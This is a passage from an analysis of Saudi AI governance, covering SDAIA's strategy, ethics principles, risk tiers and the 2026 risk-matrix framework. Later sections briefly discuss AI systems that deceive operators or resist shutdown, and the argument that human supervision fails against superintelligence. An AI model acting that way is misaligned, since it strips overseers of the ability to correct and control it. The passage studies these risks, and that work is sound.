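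SDAIA expected automation to cause "disruption" and proposed training. It did not estimate how many jobs might disappear, whereas the Emirati drafters had done so for their country. Its main worry about the labour market was a shortage of data scientists. It presented a single national data bank holding all government data as one of the kingdom's strengths, but such a bank is also an attractive target for intruders, and SDAIA did not develop its point about cybersecurity.

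The strategy has six objectives: to make the kingdom a global hub for data and AI, train a local workforce, pass welcoming laws, attract investment, support research, and spread the use of AI. The third objective is to "Enact the most welcoming legislation for Data & AI businesses and talents", and a summary of the vision includes a promise of "minimum red-tape". Under the same objective, SDAIA promised standards for the ethical use of AI as part of a regulatory framework meant to attract companies.

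The targets for 2030 were:

- basic data and AI training for about 40% of the workforce;
- about 15,000 local specialists and 5,000 experts;
- a place in the top 10 of an open data index and the top 20 for research publications;
- about 30 billion riyals ($8 billion) of foreign investment and 45 billion ($12 billion) of local investment;
- about 300 start-ups;
- "high maturity of legislative aspects".

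None of the targets measures safety, for example by counting serious incidents or the share of government systems that have passed an outside audit. The target on legislation comes closest, but SDAIA did not define "maturity", which in a plan for welcoming laws could simply mean having laws that investors like.

Like the Emirati strategy, the Saudi strategy came early, so these omissions are weak evidence of what officials feared. SDAIA's later ethics principles are better evidence.

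### The ethics principles, 2021 to 2023

SDAIA began work on its AI ethics principles in 2021, its spokesman Saeed Al-Shahrani says in Al-Eqtisadiah's *سدايا* (2026). It put a draft out for comment during a summit in Riyadh in September 2022, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022). The finished Arabic text, SDAIA's *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), is dated September 2023.

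According to Lexis' *Saudi Arabia* (2023), a legal news notice, the final version added four risk tiers for AI systems, optional registration, badges for organisations that apply the principles, and a reference to ISO 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk. SDAIA also dropped a waiver from the draft. GCC BDI's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* takes this to mean that SDAIA wants ethics to underpin every AI project in the kingdom.

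The "2.0" in that title is a commentator's label. SDAIA's cover is marked "First Version", and the Saudi chapter of Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law* treats the September 2023 text as final.

### Seven principles and four stages

SDAIA divides an AI system's development and use into four stages: planning and design, data preparation, building and performance measurement, and deployment and monitoring. It sets out duties for each stage under each of its seven principles. The table gives the main harm each principle addresses and one of its duties.

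| Principle | Harm | One of the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity and fairness | Data or algorithms put a group at a disadvantage | Choose a fairness measure and a limit before building |
| Privacy and security | Intruders cause reputational, psychological, financial or professional damage | Protect data, models and model weights |
| Humanity | A system deceives or manipulates people | Check results against human rights and Saudi cultural values |
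| Social and environmental benefits | A system damages society or nature | Keep assessing its effects after launch |
| Reliability and safety | A self-driving car fails to recognise a person | Have humans oversee irreversible and life-or-death decisions |
| Transparency and explainability | Nobody can trace a harmful decision | Give the people affected the reasons, and a way to complain |
| Accountability and responsibility | Nobody answers for a harm | Name the people responsible and make them reachable |

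An annex turns the duties into a checklist of 75 questions, including whether the organisation has a plan for stopping a system that does not work as it should and whether someone who is harmed can get compensation. Another question is whether the system encourages people to become attached to it, which was an unusual concern for an official text in 2023.

Most of this fits the common reading of Gulf documents, as does SDAIA's general advice on risk management. The advice lists data, algorithmic, compliance, operational, legal, reputational and regulatory risks, nearly all of which are risks to the organisation itself. A rejected job applicant, for example, would matter only as a possible source of legal risk to the employer.

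In one sentence under reliability and safety, SDAIA wrote that no one should use AI systems for social scoring or large-scale surveillance. The sentence does not fit that heading, because the danger comes from an AI system that works exactly as its owner wants. The state is the owner most able to watch a whole population. The principles apply to all public bodies, and the scope clause makes no exception for the police or the intelligence services.

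The sentence has weaknesses, though. SDAIA used "should not", placed the rule among the duties for the building stage, and did not say how much surveillance counts as large-scale. Its list of prohibited systems includes social scoring but not surveillance. The kingdom's security chiefs, the officials best placed to break such a rule, sat on SDAIA's first board.

### The four risk tiers

| Tier | SDAIA's examples | What SDAIA requires |
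|---|---|---|
| Little or no risk | Spam filters | Nothing, though it recommends following the principles |
| Limited risk | Technical software concerned with "function, development and performance" | Following the principles |
| High risk to basic human rights | None | Following the principles and relevant laws, with conformity assessments before and after |
| Unacceptable risk to people's safety, livelihoods or rights | Social scoring, exploiting children, distorting behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm | SDAIA does not permit these systems |

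A conformity assessment checks that a product meets a set of requirements. SDAIA did not say who must carry it out, or what result would keep a system off the market. Each organisation appoints its own AI system assessor to audit its systems and issue reports, so an employer could apparently have its own staff assess its hiring software.

The tiers resemble those in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. The Commission's proposal included a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment. SDAIA has no such list, so each organisation has to decide whether its system threatens basic rights. An organisation that wants to avoid the assessments has a reason to decide that its system poses no such threat.

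The top tier also seems to contain a drafting error, because SDAIA forbids these systems and then sets requirements for them. It says they must comply with the principles and the relevant laws, the same words it uses for high-risk systems.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company in Riyadh receives 2,000 applications for a graduate scheme and buys an AI tool to rank them. The tool learned from the records of the company's past hires.

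If the software only filtered junk out of the recruiters' inbox, it would belong in the lowest tier. A ranking tool affects who gets work, and a biased one discriminates, so it most naturally belongs in the high-risk tier. But the company's lawyer could argue for limited risk. SDAIA's example uses the Arabic word *wazifa* for "function". The word also means "job", and "job, development and performance" sounds a lot like a description of personnel software. This reading is strained, but the tier section doesn't rule it out. Under that reading, the company would have to follow the principles but could skip the conformity assessments.

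Either way, the fairness duties apply at every stage. During design, the company must work out which groups the tool could harm, choose a measure of fairness and set a limit. For example, it might decide that women should be shortlisted at no less than 80% of the rate for men. When preparing the data, it must remove sensitive personal data or justify keeping it. SDAIA's definition of sensitive data includes ethnic origin, religion, health and criminal records, but not sex. But under the fairness principle, a system must not restrict whom it serves on grounds that include sex, race, religion and age.

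If the tool shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, women reach the shortlist at 60% of the rate for men (12% against 20%), and the tool fails the company's test. SDAIA requires the company to record the reasons for the failure but does not say that it must abandon the tool. The company also chose the limit, and the same tool would have passed if the limit had been 50%. An employer that applies SDAIA's method carefully will look for bias and record what it finds, but the method also lets an employer set a standard that its tool already meets.

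After launch, the company must monitor the results, explain decisions to applicants who ask, and have a way to handle complaints. If it bought the tool, it should have checked the supplier's documentation first.

The tool would move into the prohibited tier if the company started ranking applicants by a general conduct score based on their friendships, debts and social media posts. That is social scoring, and better documentation would not make it acceptable.

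### Where a very capable general-purpose model would fall

SDAIA completed the principles about ten months after ChatGPT's release. The principles' checklist includes a question about whether chatbot users know they are dealing with a machine, but the principles do not mention general-purpose models. SDAIA defined an AI system as predictive models and algorithms that analyse data, forecast events or help with decisions. This definition fits a credit-scoring program better than a general-purpose model that can write software, advise a biologist and rank job applicants.

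Such a model could fall into any of the four tiers, depending on its use. It poses little risk when it sorts spam, probably limited risk when it drafts a letter, and high risk when it ranks the applicants in Riyadh. SDAIA forbids it if a ministry uses it to score citizens. Until someone puts the model to a particular use, its developer has no clear tier for it. The Emirati ethics guidelines of 2022 have much the same gap, because they depend on someone making a significant decision.

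The top tier, which covers unacceptable risks to people's safety, can fairly be read to include a model that gives a terrorist working help with a biological weapon. But SDAIA included no test for dangerous abilities, set no level at which a developer must stop, and gave nobody the job of deciding. Its three examples are all harmful uses, which suggests that its drafters were thinking about uses rather than a model's abilities.

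Saudi officials still attribute AI risk more to people than to the technology. Abdulrahman Al-Habib, SDAIA's senior adviser on AI governance, says in Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) that "humans are more dangerous than AI" because they build it and decide how to use it. This view makes sense for hiring software, where the employer's choices cause most of the harm. It is less helpful for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot control what every user does with it. It also leaves out systems that act against the wishes of the people running them.

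SDAIA's principles still give conscientious developers some guidance. They require operators to regularly measure the risks that a system and its capabilities pose to the outside world, and to guard against people using it to harm others. Developers must also plan how to protect a model's weights from theft. SDAIA went further in its 2026 risk framework, which covers general-purpose models such as large language models by name, according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia’s AI Risk Management Framework means for organisations*.

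### Badges for compliance

SDAIA encourages organisations to follow the principles by offering recognition. Organisations can voluntarily register, assess themselves against the checklist and apply for an "incentive badge". The badge has five levels (Aware, Adopting, Compliant, Assured and Pioneer) and is valid for one year, according to Zawya's *SDAIA explores AI regulation and governance in the Kingdom*. Organisations are assessed on SDAIA's National Data Governance Platform, and the most committed may also receive an accreditation certificate, according to Zawya's *SDAIA grants accreditation certificate to AI service providers in Saudi Arabia*. More than 40 organisations have received a certificate, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *SDAIA’s Awards AI Service Provider Accreditation Certificates to Over 40 Entities*.

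These badges have more to do with responsible AI than the Dubai AI Seal, which ranks companies by what they add to Dubai's economy. But they measure maturity, meaning how well an organisation has set up its procedures. Many of the checklist's questions are about whether a mechanism exists. The company in Riyadh could truthfully answer that it has a fairness measure, a limit and a complaints channel while its tool kept shortlisting women at 60% of the rate for men. Whether it still received a badge would depend on how closely SDAIA's assessors looked at the results.

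### Do the principles bind anyone?

Legal commentators disagree on whether the principles are binding. GCC BDI's article on them says that systems of limited or high risk "are required to comply" and that nobody may develop systems in the top risk tier. Legal Community MENA's *Saudi Arabia’s AI Ethics Principles 2.0* says the same in almost identical words. GCC BDI's article also shares its title with a client alert from the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*, so the three appear to repeat one reading rather than offer separate opinions. JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*, however, finds no AI regulations in the kingdom that have the force of law and describes the principles as a draft.

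The Arabic text of SDAIA's principles defines an "implementing entity" as any public body, private body or individual that must comply with them, and it uses similar language for the two upper tiers. Cabinet Resolution 292 of December 2019 gave SDAIA a legal basis for issuing the principles. It makes SDAIA responsible for setting policies and controls for data and AI, circulating them inside and outside government, and monitoring compliance.

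SDAIA's ethics principles contain no penalties and no procedure for taking a system off the market. SDAIA's listed tasks are to update the principles, plan their adoption, give advice, measure compliance and coordinate with other government bodies. None of these is enforcement in the ordinary sense, although Morrison Foerster quotes the phrase "enforcement authority". SDAIA measures compliance through the voluntary register, so it does not measure companies that never sign up.

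GCC BDI therefore reports the wording correctly, and JD Supra is right about the legal effect but wrong to call the text a draft. SDAIA wrote the principles as duties but gave itself no way to punish anyone who ignores them. This supports CMS's view that such texts need an enforceable law behind them. A rejected applicant in Riyadh would have to rely on a separate law.

SDAIA may work with other government bodies to apply the principles in the sectors they supervise. If a regulator made the principles a condition of its licences, companies in that sector could no longer safely ignore them.

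### The draft cybersecurity guidelines

In July 2026 the National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) asked for comments on its own guidance for AI. The guidance is meant to make organisations apply cybersecurity requirements to AI and to reduce the technology's cyber risks, according to the consultation page for NCA's *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026). NCA's *Draft of AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026) has four parts, which cover governance, defence, resilience, and the risks from suppliers and cloud providers.

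The draft covers more recent technology than the ethics principles do, including generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents. Its glossary includes model weights and prompt injection. Like the Emirati security policy of the same month, it treats attackers as the danger and the systems they target as what needs protecting. The guidelines would not bind anyone, but they are likely to influence later rules, according to *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), a briefing by the advisory firm DGA Group.

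### Stricter drafts, but no AI law

SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy, published for comment in April 2026, is the most demanding of the year's texts. It again has four risk tiers, now called critical, high, limited and low. According to Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026), the policy would add registration for certain AI applications, audits of high-risk systems, ethics labels, and a controlled environment for testing new products. Developers would also have to embed watermarks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026).

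The draft is clearer about who must act when something goes wrong than the checklist, which asks about having a plan to stop a faulty system. Organisations would need a way to report incidents and would have to keep stress-testing their systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026) reports that after a serious incident, a government body would have to notify SDAIA immediately and shut the system down as far as necessary to limit further harm. In that account, the duty to shut down applies to government bodies, not private companies.

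The policy's status is less clear. The OECD added it to its database in September 2026 as *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), but there is no public sign that SDAIA has made it binding. Access Partnership cautions that the draft is not an AI-specific law.

Saudi Arabia had not passed a law regulating AI by early December 2026, and the draft Global AI Hub Law would not have regulated it either. In August 2026 the Cabinet approved the statute of the International Center for AI Research in Riyadh, but the statute does not regulate AI systems (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research*, 2026).

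DGA Group expects binding rules to follow the guidance eventually. It also notes that SDAIA consulted in July on an AI-First Policy, which would make AI the default option for government services and operations. Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تحذر من مخاطر تسارع الذكاء الاصطناعي دون حوكمة* (2026) reports that SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, defended expanding the use of AI and regulating it at the same time at a press briefing in September. He warned of the risks of handing consequential decisions to AI without enough oversight, and added that the aim was not to slow innovation.

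## How the Saudi national framework scores AI risks

SDAIA's ethics principles put a whole AI system into one of four tiers. Its 2026 National AI Risk Management Framework instead has an organisation list the separate things that could go wrong with a system and score each one from 1 to 16. SDAIA had a broader range of harms in mind than the common reading of Gulf documents would predict. But the scoring rule, which affects which harms an organisation will deal with first, gives rare disasters little weight.

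### Scope, status and date

The framework applies to all public and private organisations in every sector in the kingdom. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, SDAIA wrote it for developers, for operators who run AI systems, and for policymakers, who should check whether existing regulations are good enough. To prepare it, SDAIA surveyed AI use and existing rules in the kingdom, then compared foreign frameworks, consulted specialists and studied what users would need. The framework cites Islamic values such as justice, human dignity and doing no harm as its foundation, and reuses SDAIA's seven ethics principles.

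The framework is guidance. SDAIA presented it as a "guiding methodology" to more than 150 specialists from 45 organisations at a forum in Riyadh, according to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* classifies it as a "testing requirement", but the law firm Gowling WLG reports that it contains no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. The firm's description is more convincing, because a policy tracker has to give every text a standard label. Gowling WLG still expects the framework to influence later decisions on enforcement and liability.

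Accounts also differ on the date. Gowling WLG says SDAIA published the framework in April 2026. Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reports the launch on 14 July, the date Digital Policy Alert gives for its adoption. Most likely the document is dated April and SDAIA launched it publicly in July. The US International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT*, a notice to American exporters, invited them to comment on an earlier draft. It described the draft as separating low-risk from high-risk applications, with compliance requirements for developers, which sounds more like regulation than the final method does.

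### The five phases

Gowling WLG divides the framework into five phases, which an organisation repeats for as long as it uses the AI system. Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks* lists four because it combines identification and assessment.

1. **Context and scope.** The organisation describes the system, its permitted and forbidden uses, its inputs and outputs, and how much it does without a person. It also decides which changes will trigger a new assessment.
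2. **Identification.** It lists the risks under seven categories. For each risk it records whether a person or the system would be the source, whether the harm would be intentional, whether it would arise before or after launch, and which weak points would let it happen.
3. **Assessment.** It rates how likely each risk is and how bad the result would be, then multiplies the two ratings.
4. **Treatment.** It avoids the risk by changing or stopping the system, reduces it with safeguards, transfers part of it through a contract or insurance, or accepts it. Every safeguard gets an owner, a timeline and a measure of success. The organisation then scores what remains and decides whether to approve the system, launch it with conditions, limit it or stop it.
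5. **Monitoring.** It tracks errors, fairness and changes in the data against warning levels, keeps its list of risks up to date, and investigates incidents.

The fourth phase is more specific than the Emirati charter about who must act. The charter encourages removing risky systems but doesn't specify who should remove them. In the fourth phase, someone inside the organisation is responsible for each safeguard, and someone must make a formal decision about launch. But the organisation judges itself throughout. It may accept a risk within agreed limits, and it writes its internal policies to suit its own risk tolerance. A level of risk that suits a bank's shareholders may still be too high for its customers or for people who have never dealt with it.

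### Seven categories, probably from MIT

Published sources give at least three versions of the risk categories. The Saudi newspaper Okaz lists privacy and data protection, cybersecurity, fairness, reliability and safety, transparency, accountability, and social and environmental risks. This list is nearly the same as the ethics principles, except that it omits "humanity" and separates privacy from security. Alriyadh Daily's report on the forum mentions technical, regulatory, ethical and operational risks. Gowling WLG gives a different set of seven, with examples of each.

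Okaz's version of the list fits the common reading well, since most of its categories concern ethics or cybersecurity. Gowling WLG's version fits it less well because it has separate categories for deliberate misuse and for the relationship between people and machines, and it mentions job losses and loss of human control.

Gowling WLG's list is probably the accurate one, because it closely matches a well-known source. *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), by Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, collects 777 risks from 43 published frameworks and sorts them into seven domains. SDAIA's seven categories match those domains one for one, in the same order. The repository and SDAIA's second phase also both sort each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. Gowling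 WLG does not mention the repository, but SDAIA did study foreign frameworks, and so many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

| SDAIA's category | Gowling WLG's examples | MIT's domain | In MIT's domain, but not among the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, discrimination and harm | Unfair treatment, hate speech, unequal performance across groups | Discrimination and toxicity | Nothing |
| Privacy and security | Data leaks, identity theft, system weaknesses | Privacy and security | Nothing |
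| Misinformation | Wrong or misleading outputs, information bubbles | Misinformation | Nothing |
| Harmful use | Disinformation, spying, fraud, cyberattacks | Malicious actors and misuse | Weapons and mass harm |
| Human-machine interaction | Over-reliance, too much trust, loss of human control | Human-computer interaction | Nothing |
| Socioeconomic and environmental impacts | Inequality, job losses, carbon footprint | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Concentration of power, competitive races, failures of governance |
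| Safety and limitations | A system doing things it was not meant to do, poor reliability, several systems interacting | AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, AI welfare |

The Saudi framework keeps the repository's everyday harms almost intact. The gaps are mostly in the most severe harms and in those that involve people in power. Gowling WLG's examples are brief and may be selective, so a harm's absence from the second-to-last column is weaker evidence than its presence. Still, the pattern is much the same in three of the categories.

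The MIT entry on "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covers systems that work against the people running them, for example by deceiving them or resisting a shutdown. The nearest Saudi phrase, about a system doing things it was not meant to do, could cover a model that hides its intentions, but it also covers a billing program that sends an invoice twice. An organisation could therefore fill in the whole form without considering whether a system might work against the people running it.

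SDAIA kept the name "loss of human control" but placed the risk under human-machine interaction, beside over-reliance and too much trust. The matching entry in the repository is mainly about people who hand over decisions to AI and lose some of their independence as a result, such as an official who approves whatever the software recommends. This harm is real and common, but it falls well short of catastrophic risk. SDAIA therefore softened both ideas without dropping either completely.

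The ethics principles had missed that large models can show unexpected new abilities. According to Gowling WLG, SDAIA does cite this as one reason AI is hard to predict. SDAIA treats it as a difficulty for whoever has to assess the model, and does not ask which new abilities would be dangerous.

### How the score works

The formula is:

**risk level = likelihood × impact**

Likelihood has four ratings, based on the chance of the event happening within one year: Rare (under 1%), Unlikely (1–10%), Likely (10–50%) and Near-Certain (50% or more). To choose one, an organisation considers how widely people use the system, how strong the safeguards are, how easily things could go wrong and whether similar problems have happened before.

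Impact runs from Low through Medium and High to Catastrophic. The choice depends on how severe the harm is, how many people or systems it affects, how sensitive the data or decisions are, and how quickly someone can put things right. Both ratings convert to a number from 1 to 4, so multiplying them gives this grid:

| | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
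|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare (1)** | 1, Low | 2, Low | 3, Medium | 4, Medium |
| **Unlikely (2)** | 2, Low | 4, Medium | 6, Medium | 8, High |
| **Likely (3)** | 3, Medium | 6, Medium | 9, High | 12, High |
| **Near-Certain (4)** | 4, Medium | 8, High | 12, High | 16, Catastrophic |

The framework uses "catastrophic" only as a scoring term, for both its top impact rating and its top band. SDAIA gives the top impact rating, a 4, to threats to public safety, loss of basic rights and large leaks of sensitive data, so a leak of a million patients' records and an epidemic that kills a million people would both score 4.

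SDAIA's definition of risk covers likelihood, severity and uncertainty about how a model will behave with new data and conditions, but its formula leaves out the uncertainty. Gowling WLG identifies this uncertainty as what distinguishes AI risk from ordinary operational risk. Because the formula omits it, two systems with the same estimated likelihood and impact get the same score, even if engineers have studied one for ten years and the other for a week. An assessor could raise the less-studied system's likelihood rating to account for this, but the formula does not require it.

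### The agency that drafts reports

SDAIA's example is a government agency whose staff use a large language model to prepare internal updates, memos, meeting summaries and first drafts. As precautions, a person reviews all output before anyone uses it, the model runs on internal or approved government infrastructure, and staff may enter only information that is neither sensitive nor classified. The assessment still identifies eight risks, follows each through the five phases, and rates them all Medium.

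As an invented example, suppose the model sometimes puts a wrong figure in a meeting summary and a busy reviewer misses it. The agency would classify this as misinformation that the system causes unintentionally after launch. In an office that summarises hundreds of meetings, the error is nearly certain to happen at least once a year, so its likelihood scores 4. If the only harm is a confused follow-up meeting, the impact is Low and scores 1. The overall score is 4, or Medium. The agency might then require staff to check every figure against the minutes and make a manager responsible for the checks. If the yearly chance of a missed error fell below 10%, the overall score would fall to 2, or Low.

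This is a sensible way to run a memo tool. Someone has thought about what could go wrong, written it down, picked a remedy and checked whether it helped. Many agencies would probably just buy the software without this exercise. The ratings are less informative, because Medium covers seven of the grid's 16 squares and doesn't help the agency choose which of its eight risks to tackle first.

### A rare catastrophe

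Suppose a utility wants an AI agent to run the desalination plants that supply a large city. Its engineers estimate a 0.9% chance each year of a summer failure that cuts off the city's water for long enough to kill thousands of people. The likelihood is Rare and the impact Catastrophic, so the score is 1 × 4 = 4, or Medium, the same score as the wrong figure in the meeting summary.

If the yearly chance stays the same and each year is independent, the chance of at least one such failure in ten years is 1 − 0.991¹⁰, or about 8.6%. Few people would choose to live in a city with that risk. Yet the framework allows a utility with a policy of accepting Medium risks to accept this one, as long as it reviews the risk regularly. The framework also allows the utility to refuse to run the plants this way, and it might well do so.

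A small change in the estimate can also change the rating. If the engineers changed their figure from 0.9% to 1.1%, the score would double to 8 and the risk would become High. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented AI failure that precisely. SDAIA acknowledges the general problem, listing a lack of good standard measurements and the gap between tests and real use among the difficulties. It also bases likelihood partly on whether similar problems have happened before, which tends to lower the estimate for any disaster that would be the first of its kind.

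A catastrophe reaches the top band only if it is at least 50% likely within a year. One with a 49% chance scores 12 and counts as High, though at the same yearly rate it would have about a 74% chance of happening within two years.

### What critics and defenders of risk matrices say

Grids of this kind are called risk matrices. Engineers and managers have used them for decades, and critics found the same faults in them long before anyone applied them to language models. The best-known critique is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox showed mathematically that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He found that when frequent events tend to be mild and severe events tend to be rare, matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks often follow that pattern,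 since small errors happen every day and disasters may never happen.

SDAIA's grid can produce both faults. Suppose a Medium-impact event harms 20 people and a Catastrophic one harms 20,000. The average harm per year is the number of people harmed multiplied by the event's yearly chance.

| Event | Yearly chance | People harmed | Average harmed per year | SDAIA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic impact | 0.9% | 20,000 | 180 | 4, Medium |
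| Medium impact | 5% | 20 | 1 | 4, Medium |
| Medium impact | 60% | 20 | 12 | 8, High |

The first two events get the same score, although the average harm from the first is 180 times as great. The third scores higher than the first, although its average harm is only a fifteenth as great. This happens because the ratings rise in steps of one, while the quantities they represent can rise tenfold or a thousandfold. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2013), Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel reviewed the oil and gas industry's use of matrices and argued that such faults are inherent in the tool and make its rankings arbitrary.

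Defenders can answer that a matrix is meant to be a rough tool. It gives a hospital manager and a software supplier a common vocabulary, makes people discuss their assumptions, and takes an afternoon rather than a research project to complete. For the chance of an AI disaster, the alternative is often an exact-looking calculation based on a guess. SDAIA also wrote its framework for single organisations, most of which use AI for ordinary work such as drafting, sorting and forecasting and have little reason to estimate the chance of an epidemic.

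This is a good defence of using the method at the ministry, but a weaker defence of the framework as a whole, because SDAIA also addressed the framework to developers and included general-purpose models in its scope. A company that trains such a model would get the same grid as the ministry, whereas the safety frameworks of leading AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The defence also doesn't explain why SDAIA included threats to public safety in its impact ratings if it expected only ordinary office software.

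SDAIA could fix this fairly easily. Nijs Jan Duijm's *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015) discusses how a matrix's colours can express a special aversion to major accidents. To rate every catastrophic impact as at least High, SDAIA would have to recolour only the square where Rare meets Catastrophic. It could also add a rule outside the grid, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide with much the same account of why AI risk is hard to measure. That rule, which has no 50% threshold, says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until someone can manage those risks sufficiently.

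Recolouring a square would not solve the problem of adding up risks across organisations. Suppose each of the 45 organisations at SDAIA's forum ran a system with an independent 0.9% yearly chance of catastrophic failure. Each would rate the failure Rare and the risk Medium. But the chance of at least one failure in a given year would be about 33%, which is Likely on SDAIA's scale, so the group's score would be 12 instead of 4.

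The kingdom's cybersecurity regulator, the NCA, has planned for this kind of problem in its own field. Its *National Framework for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026), published about a week after SDAIA's launch, covers risks to single organisations and to the country as a whole. Gowling WLG describes nothing comparable in SDAIA's method, where each organisation keeps its own list of risks. If many of the 45 rented the same model, their failures would be linked. There would be fewer bad years, but one flaw could cause all their systems to fail in the same week, and each organisation would have assessed only its own share of the damage.

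## Where advanced and catastrophic AI risks appear in Gulf documents

Loss of human control, engineered pandemics and machines smarter than people appear in Gulf writing on AI, though mostly outside the national strategies and ethics principles. SDAIA has studied how to govern AGI, and another Saudi agency wants to build it. A scholar at a security university in Riyadh has warned of human extinction. G42 has published rules for what it will do if one of its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The common reading of Gulf documents leaves these texts out. How much they weaken that reading depends on who wrote each one and whether a government acted on it.

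### AGI in Saudi policy

At SDAIA's Global AI Summit in Riyadh in September 2024, Boston Consulting Group presented a paper on AGI's uses, its technical and ethical problems and ways to govern it, according to Zawya's *Boston Consulting Group unveils comprehensive evaluation of Artificial General Intelligence*. In 2025 SDAIA produced its own study, "Foresight on the Governance of Artificial General Intelligence".

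SDAIA defines AGI as AI that can perform intellectual tasks at a human level. It distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which handles particular tasks, and from superintelligence, which would outperform people at nearly everything. Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Study Discloses Revolution of Artificial General Intelligence* reports that SDAIA cites some experts who expect AGI by 2030 and others who expect it between 2040 and 2060.

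SDAIA says it is worried that the technology is advancing faster than regulation. It notes that countries take different approaches and that no specific frameworks exist for regulating AGI, so it wants governments to coordinate. Neither Alriyadh Daily nor Leaders MENA's *SDAIA Study Highlights the Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence* describes who might be harmed or how, and neither mentions loss of control, misuse or job losses. Short news items often omit such details, so this is weak evidence about the study itself. But both articles include economic growth, scientific breakthroughs and the $500 billion Stargate project in the United States. They cover the same points in much the same order, which suggests that they draw on one SDAIA announcement and that the emphasis on opportunity is SDAIA's.

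The kingdom also aims to build "aligned" AGI by 2050. Mohammed Alotaibi, acting head of its Research, Development and Innovation Authority, presented this as one of three long-term national research goals in February 2025 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. The other two were five AI-powered "cognitive cities" by 2040 and a working large-scale quantum computer by 2045. Middle East AI News' *AGI by 2050 tops Saudi R&D goals*, which reported the AGI goal, called it perhaps the least likely of the three.

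An aligned system pursues the goals people intend. The word "aligned" therefore sets a kind of safety condition, because an AGI that deceived its operators would not qualify. Imam Abdulrahman bin Faisal University (IAU) has a matching goal among its research priorities for 2025 to 2030. It wants a "safe" AI that learns and works autonomously "in favor of humans" by 2050.

Other goals on the university's list have numerical targets, such as adding five years to healthy life expectancy by 2040 or reusing 30% of industrial raw materials, but the list gives no measure for "safe." Neither version of the AGI goal includes a test for alignment or instructions for what researchers should do if they have a very capable system in 2049 and cannot show that it is safe. The safety condition applies to the finished system and does not limit the work leading up to it.

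The goal is also hard to reconcile with the forecasts in SDAIA's study. If AGI arrives by 2030, someone else will probably have built it 20 years before the kingdom plans to. Saudi officials would then need rules for foreign AGI in Saudi data centres and ministries long before they needed rules for their own laboratories.

### Superintelligence as a security threat

A much blunter text, *Artificial Superintelligence and Arab National Security* (El-Adawy, 2023), came out in July 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Adel El-Adawy directs the Future Studies Unit at Naif Arab University for Security Sciences in Riyadh, which trains security officials from across the Arab world. El-Adawy argued that these officials were neglecting the danger.

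El-Adawy argued that developers now control AI largely through human feedback and supervision, which work only while people can judge what a system is doing. These methods would fail with a superintelligent system because its abilities would exceed those of its supervisors. If its aims differed from human values, people might be unable to correct it. They would also have little time to adjust after its public release, given that ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months. He concluded that Arab states had to prepare in advance because containing the danger later could be impossible.

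El-Adawy's argument is weakest where it reasons from today's methods to future ones. Unaided humans may well fail to supervise AI, but developers are also trying to use AI to supervise AI, and he did not consider whether that could work. The OpenAI announcement he cited was for a project to find such methods. Still, his case for preparing early requires only a fair chance that the new methods will fail or arrive late.

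Several of the dangers he described would be catastrophic. Terrorists could use AI to make biological and chemical weapons or engineer a pandemic. Robot soldiers that set their own intermediate goals might eliminate whatever stood in their way. The United States, China and Russia might each build a superintelligence with its own worldview, and the systems could come into conflict.

El-Adawy gave as much attention to the risk of Arab societies losing control to foreign companies. He feared that chatbots would gradually replace Arab and Islamic norms with their designers' values, and compared large technology companies' power over data to colonialism. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being possible, because it applies to chatbots that already exist.

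His nine recommendations are milder than his warnings. Most would bring more AI into Arab states and their security services, through computing power, recruitment, training and partnerships. He proposed an Arab treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, but only one recommendation, for research into "robust control mechanisms", directly addresses a superintelligence that escapes human control. He also suggested that Arab investment funds consider buying into xAI, then Elon Musk's new company, to gain influence over how it developed AI. xAI is now one of Humain's partners, though there is no sign that the article contributed to the partnership.

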